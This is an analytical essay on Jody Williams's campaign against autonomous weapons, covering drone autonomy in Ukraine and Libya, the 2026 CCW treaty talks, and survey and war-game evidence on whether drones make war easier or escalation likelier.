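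Governments at the Geneva talks objected that autonomy was too complex to define. Some already had defensive systems that worked without a person approving each shot. Williams told Mitra that these countries denied having autonomous weapons because they feared a treaty would cover such systems. She accepted that no human could react in time to a barrage of incoming missiles, although "one could argue about that too". Asked whether defensive use of autonomous weapons would be legitimate, she said it would depend, since weapons supposedly built for defence are too often used in attacks.

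Williams regarded the argument over definitions as a delaying tactic. She said negotiators settle a weapon's final definition at the end, and a working one was easy enough because with a drone, a person decides to push the button. But in 2015 she had also described a commander pushing buttons to release a swarm of autonomous aircraft, so the difference must lie in what the person decides. A drone operator chooses a target, while the swarm's commander leaves that choice to the machines. Many real weapons fall between the two, and although Williams admitted there were "complexities", her working definition does not settle how to classify these weapons.

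### What armies had by late 2026

In 2012 Goose reported that most roboticists expected fully autonomous weapons to take at least 10 years, and perhaps 20 or 30, although some thought cruder versions might be a few years away. Campaigners later shortened their own estimates. Williams told Mitra in 2016 that the campaigners used to speak of a couple of decades, until roboticists told them that this was crazy and that the weapons were "essentially real". Reuters reported that in March 2019 she and other activists warned in Berlin that armies could deploy the weapons in three or four years.

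The most frequently cited first case came only a year later, in Libya in 2020. Owuamanam recounts that an armed drone designed to destroy itself on impact reportedly attacked retreating fighters without a person authorising the strike. The United Nations experts who reported the episode wrote that such weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but they did not establish that one of them had chosen a human target.

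On 23 April 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, the head of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's office, told the Kyiv Security Forum that developers had drones that could identify targets independently and that Ukraine needed to scale up the technology, according to the President of Ukraine's *Kyrylo Budanov Discussed Negotiations, Drone Technologies, and the Impact of Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). He did not specify whether a person or the drone would then decide to attack.

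In October 2026 Kuzakov and Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, headlined a report on Ukrainian forces "Found it, hit it. No operator any more". According to the quotation below the headline, the AI spots a target from a kilometre away, when a person may not even see it, and marks it with a small square. Someone was apparently still watching the screen, which is a little less radical than the headline suggests.

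Other uses of AI don't affect the decision to fire. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) describes what it calls the world's first AI-controlled mission by a ground robot, but the Ukrainian brigade was testing a navigation system.

Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian drone designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. Russia began developing self-guiding drones in 2023 and hit Kyiv with them on 2 December. The attack does not prove that the drones chose their targets, because they could have guided themselves to a place that a person had picked beforehand.

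Israel had the radar-hunting Harpy long before Williams wrote about armed drones in 2011. The Pentagon's 2012 directive left the United States room for similar weapons by requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force rather than human approval of each target. But the drones that have attacked boats since September 2025 are the type Williams wrote about, and a person still decides when they fire.

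This evidence suggests that by late 2026 several armies could attack without a human decision, but most drone strikes still involved one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists, who had no motive to understate the number, told the Associated Press that drones that strike independently had appeared only in select instances. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reports that Zelenskyy also described AI-led battlefield decisions as a future possibility, warning that they could come as soon as next year.

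The roboticists Goose cited look about right, and the 2019 warning was somewhat early unless a few isolated uses count as deployment. Williams was right that weapons were moving toward choosing their own targets. But the Predator and Reaper, which she called "Model Ts", still have human operators, and autonomy has advanced fastest in drones that fly into their targets and explode.

### Jamming

The war in Ukraine also suggests that jamming is pushing drones toward autonomy, a cause Williams did not name. A remotely flown drone depends on a radio link. An enemy can flood the frequency with noise, so that the pilot loses the picture and the controls, and can also jam satellite navigation. Onboard software lets the drone carry on. The Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026) describes AI helping drones and missiles to navigate, recognise targets and correct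 their course under jamming. In the simplest arrangement, the pilot picks a target and the software completes the attack after the link fails, which keeps a human in the loop. If the link fails before anyone has picked a target, the drone must either abandon the attack or choose a target itself.

Budanov's remarks fit this explanation. He asked for artificial intelligence and new ways of transmitting control signals because he believed that Ukraine and Russia had both reached the limit of what they had. Better transmission would keep the operator connected, while AI could make the operator unnecessary.

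Campaigners had expected enemy interference to be an argument against autonomous weapons. Goose mentioned countermeasures as another thing that could make a killer robot go wrong, and Williams warned that anyone who could hack a swarm could redirect it. In Ukraine, however, interference with remotely flown drones has become a main reason for making them autonomous.

This weakens her argument in VICE that the military need for autonomous weapons would be invented. Ukraine had a pressing need before such weapons were common, and it was defending itself against an invasion. Rivalry still matters, since each side has to keep up with the other, and companies still profit. Armed drones did lead toward autonomous ones, as she predicted, but largely because enemies learned to cut the link between the drone and its operator.

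### The treaty talks

Diplomats have not kept up with the technology. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 to 6, and seven countries, led by no major military power, proposed that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 open negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, delegates had replaced it with "elaborate" and deleted a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". They agreed to work by consensus until 2028 on an "instrument" of uncertain legal force, which leaves Russia and the United States each with a veto. Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, concluded that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. Williams had told Mitra much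 the same in 2016. She said that consensus "really means dictatorship by one" and that countries could in theory negotiate the next treaty anywhere, even in her living room if her house were big enough. The landmine treaty, she said, had succeeded because its supporters left the CCW.

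## Do distance and automation make it easier to go to war?

Williams also opposed fully autonomous weapons because they might make governments readier to go to war. On Democracy Now! in 2012, she asked how much easier it would be for the United States to go to war once its soldiers no longer had to face death, "when we already go to war so easily". Four years later she explained to Mitra that governments would not have to worry about "dead bodies coming to upset your public". Both remarks were about fully autonomous weapons, but her argument about what leaders lose politically at home by using force also applies to armed drones, whose crews may be thousands of miles from the enemy. Most of the evidence comes from drones.

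In May 2014 Williams delivered a statement from more than 20 Nobel Peace laureates to the Geneva talks. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014), they warned that killer robots "might make going to war easier" and cause civilians to bear more of the harm. Goose had explained the second point in 2012, saying that taking soldiers off the battlefield reduces military casualties but puts civilians at greater risk.

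Williams had quoted a fuller version of the argument in her 2011 article. In March 2010 Edward Barrett, who taught ethics at the US Naval Academy, told a House subcommittee that uncrewed weapons "could encourage unjust wars". A just war has to be a last resort, but if war costs less, Barrett argued, leaders may search less rigorously for peaceful alternatives. Less visible weapons may also help them get around legitimate authority. But he added that lower costs also make it easier to pursue just causes, and that the dangers "do not require us to maximize war costs". He wanted the people who decide on war to be better informed and more closely monitored. Williams did not dispute this for drones, but wrote that it "does not go far enough" for fully autonomous weapons.

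Drones spare armies the trouble of taking prisoners as well as the deaths of their own soldiers. Williams also quoted Robert Baer, a former CIA agent, who said that intelligence agencies and armies find it easier to kill people than to capture them. He said that "no one really ever questions a killing", whereas a prisoner brings responsibility and "headaches".

### An example with invented numbers

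Drones could kill fewer people per operation and still kill more people overall. Suppose a government is considering five operations with expected gains of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and it launches any operation whose gain exceeds the political damage. If sending troops causes political damage of 7, it launches the two operations worth 8 and 10. If using drones reduces the damage to 3, it launches four. If each troop operation kills 20 people and each drone operation kills 12, total deaths rise from 40 to 48.

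The result depends heavily on how far the political cost falls, and also on how many people each operation kills. If drones lower the cost only to 5, the government launches three operations and 36 people die, fewer than with troops. If drones lower it to 3, the government launches twice as many operations as with troops, so total deaths fall only if each drone operation kills fewer than 10 people.

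The example also assumes that the government would have done nothing in the two extra cases. If it would otherwise have sent troops, drones save lives. The extra operations have expected gains of only 4 and 6, which fits Barrett's worry that making force easier to use encourages unnecessary wars. But an operation that gains the government little might still greatly benefit other people, for instance by stopping a massacre.

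### The operator's conscience

Williams's other argument is psychological. She cited Dave Grossman, a retired American officer who wrote *On Killing*, for the view that physical and emotional distance from a victim makes killing easier. Peter Singer, the expert on military robots, wrote that drone operators can easily forget they are not "gods from afar". Alston, the UN investigator, and the human rights lawyer Hina Shamsi warned of a "PlayStation mentality" among young people who had grown up with video games and now killed with joysticks. They asked whether commanders would start to prefer killing people to capturing them, and accept weaker intelligence and more civilian deaths.

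The drone operator in Williams's 2011 article kills people from behind a screen and goes home to dinner, apparently untroubled. But in *Killer Robots: A Third Revolution in Warfare?*, which she wrote for the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs in April 2019 or later, she said that many drone pilots were "deeply and negatively affected" and that this led to high turnover. She cited an interview in which four former pilots opposed the military's reliance on drones. One called an operation he had taken part in "cowardly murder". Another learned after leaving that the strikes he had been involved in had killed 1,626 people.

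Williams used the example of these men to make a new argument against autonomy. In her view, autonomous drones would remove an emotional restraint on killing, because they would not quit in distress or give interviews, and this would make it easier to go to war.

The pictures of the untroubled operator and the disturbed one are compatible if distance makes it easier to fire but no easier to live with afterward. A drone's camera may also reduce the emotional distance, since an operator can watch a person for days and then see the body. But Williams cannot treat both kinds of operator as typical.

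Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed 1,084 operators for *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (2014) and found that 4.3 percent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. For *Mental health diagnoses and counseling among pilots of remotely piloted aircraft* (2013), Otto and Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. They found no significant difference in the rate of mental health problems after adjusting for differences such as age and past deployments. Medical records probably miss some cases, because pilots may avoid seeking help when a diagnosis could ground them. An operator can also regret a killing, or resign over it, without having a disorder.

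It is less clear that operators' distress restrains anyone. Williams gave no example of a strike, let alone a war, that it prevented, and the air force can train replacements. The interviews may matter more, because former operators can tell the public about strikes that the government keeps secret. If so, removing operators would make war politically easier, because fewer witnesses could speak about it.

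Human emotions can also make war crueller. On Democracy Now! in 2012, Tom Standage of The Economist argued that engineers could program robot soldiers not to rape or burn villages, and that robots would not feel anger or excitement in combat. Williams replied that robots would not feel compassion either, and that soldiers often consider other circumstances when deciding whether to kill. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows whether robots would make war more frequent.

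### Do people support wars more readily when drones fight them?

In early 2015, Walsh, a political scientist, and Schulzke, who studies military ethics, tested the political argument on more than 3,000 Americans recruited online (*The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2015). They gave each participant one of 12 mock news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. In each story, the attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, for one of four purposes: fighting terrorists, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, stopping mass killings, or saving a government from violent overthrow.

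Participants supported drone strikes more than ground attacks for all four purposes. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except for stopping mass killings. But the differences were small: average support stayed between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve", and replacing ground troops with drones changed support by about as much as it differed between women and men. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public toward war but would rarely make an unpopular war popular.

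Even this modest estimate may be too high. Participants who read that the military will use drones may assume that the mission is too dangerous for troops, so the scenarios they compare may differ in more than the weapon. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) repeated the research design in three experiments, but led participants to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support for the attack was then no different for drones than for ground troops. In surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, respondents preferred drone strikes to traditional operations, but telling them about the lower risk to soldiers made no significant difference.

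These results weaken the claim that the public is more likely to support starting a war if drones will fight it. They are a weaker test of Williams's remark about dead bodies, which concerns how people react after soldiers have died. Leaders may also fear a backlash that surveys suggest would be small.

American presidents have cited the low risk to American soldiers to avoid a vote in Congress. A 1973 law requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. In June 2011 the Obama administration argued that its part in the bombing of Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because there were no American ground troops there and no serious threat of American casualties. In November 2025 the Trump administration argued that the boat strikes did not count either, because the drones' targets were too far away to endanger Americans. These cases support Williams's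 argument better than the surveys do, although the Libyan campaign also used piloted aircraft.

Schleusener's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons* proposes ways to "restore friction where political cost has diminished". Congress would have to renew the authority for semi-autonomous lethal weapons every two years, and a named person would have to take responsibility for each lethal action. This resembles the monitoring Barrett wanted.

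### What happens when someone shoots down a drone?

Even if drones make states more willing to start a fight, that need not lead to a larger war. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and an air force reserve officer, used war games to compare responses to the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each 30 minutes to plan a response to a fictional crisis. A country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other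 three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and an officer on one of them said, "The gloves are off." None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. They joked about the loss, with one officer asking, "Where do you bury the survivors?", and proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force.

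Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only seven games. If three teams had been certain to choose strikes whatever they lost, random assignment would have given the crewed plane to exactly those three only 1 time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who favoured milder retaliation for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Elected leaders might respond differently because they have to worry more about public opinion.

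The clearest real case is from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American naval surveillance drone worth $130 million. Trump stressed that "we had nobody in the drone" and said a crew would have made "a big, big difference". He wrote on Twitter that he had called off strikes ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him they would kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) concludes that because the aircraft was a drone, the incident did not start a wider war.

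Trump's words support that explanation, but he came close to bombing Iran anyway, and the expected deaths also influenced him. Losing a crew does not always lead to strikes. In 1969, North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane, killing 31 Americans. The United States mobilised a large force but did not attack.

The absence of a crew may also have made Iran more willing to fire. MIT Political Science's *A new world of warcraft* notes that Iran wanted to show its displeasure and chose to target a drone rather than a crewed reconnaissance plane. In a separate war game, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. Drones can thus cause incidents that would not otherwise have happened, even if they stay small.

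Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, concluded from war games, surveys and the history of American and Israeli drone operations that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. He argues that they limit escalation because they gather intelligence that can prevent a more serious conflict, their attacks offend the target state's honour less, and their losses provoke less retaliation. At a talk in Boston described by Vercesi (2026), in *The Remote Revolution*, he called the greater willingness to start confrontations a "moral hazard", which is close to what Williams and Barrett feared.

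Including the risk of escalation can reverse the result of the earlier example. Suppose each operation with troops has a 2 percent chance of causing a war that kills 1,000 people, and each drone operation has a 0.5 percent chance. Expected deaths then rise from 40 to 80 for the two troop operations, and from 48 to 68 for the four drone operations. Drones still make the use of force more frequent, but fewer people die on average.

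But Lin-Greenberg's war games measured how a state reacts to losing a machine, and the strikes Williams condemned killed people. Kilcullen and Exum, the former military men she quoted on civilian casualties, wrote that every dead non-combatant meant "an alienated family, a new desire for revenge" and more recruits for the militants. A campaign can therefore prolong the fighting it was supposed to end, even if it avoids a war between states.

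### Saving soldiers and replacing larger wars

Defenders of drones reply that sparing soldiers' lives, a benefit Williams acknowledged, matters in itself, and that a few strikes may replace an invasion. Walsh and Schulzke also suggested that lower inhibitions about using force could make it easier to stop atrocities, though their participants slightly preferred piloted aircraft for that purpose.

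Whether drones replace larger wars depends on what a government would have done without them. In Pakistan, the CIA's drones hit people whom American troops in Afghanistan could not reach, so the alternative to many strikes may have been no attack. At sea, the alternative was often arrest, because the Coast Guard had long stopped and boarded suspected drug boats before the military began destroying them. This looks like the preference for killing over capture that Alston and Shamsi feared, although the military could have sunk the boats with piloted aircraft.

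Drones do the most to make war politically easier when only one side can strike from a safe distance. American drone crews in Nevada attacked militants who could not strike back at them. Ukraine and Russia both use drones in enormous numbers, yet their war has killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers on each side. Many operators in Ukraine work within range of enemy weapons, and infantry still have to hold ground under drone attack.

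The war in Ukraine is weaker evidence on whether drones help to start wars, because Russia invaded in 2022 with a large army and has kept fighting despite huge losses. Williams's argument about dead bodies applies better to democracies, where voters can remove leaders who wage unpopular wars, than to a government that suppresses dissent.

### What would full autonomy add?

Walsh and Schulzke pointed out that autonomous drones cannot make operators who are already far from the battlefield any safer. Remote control may therefore have already caused most of the drop in political resistance to war that Williams feared from autonomy. Autonomous machines could reduce that resistance further if they replaced soldiers on the ground. An army that did not need an operator for every drone could also fight in more places at once.

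Autonomy could also make escalation harder to control. In her Georgetown article, Williams imagined two commanders sending swarms of autonomous jets against each other, with neither side knowing how the other had programmed its aircraft. She thought the fighting could spiral out of control and perhaps even lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Lin-Greenberg's officers had half an hour to decide that a Predator did not justify a war, but Jack Shanahan, an American general whom Williams quoted, predicted in 2019 that future fighting would play out "in microseconds at times".

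If machines also chose how to retaliate, officers might have no chance to hold back. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg listed greater autonomy among the unanswered questions and stressed that his findings describe probabilities. The restraint he observed came from people who had time to decide how to respond and knew they had lost only a machine.
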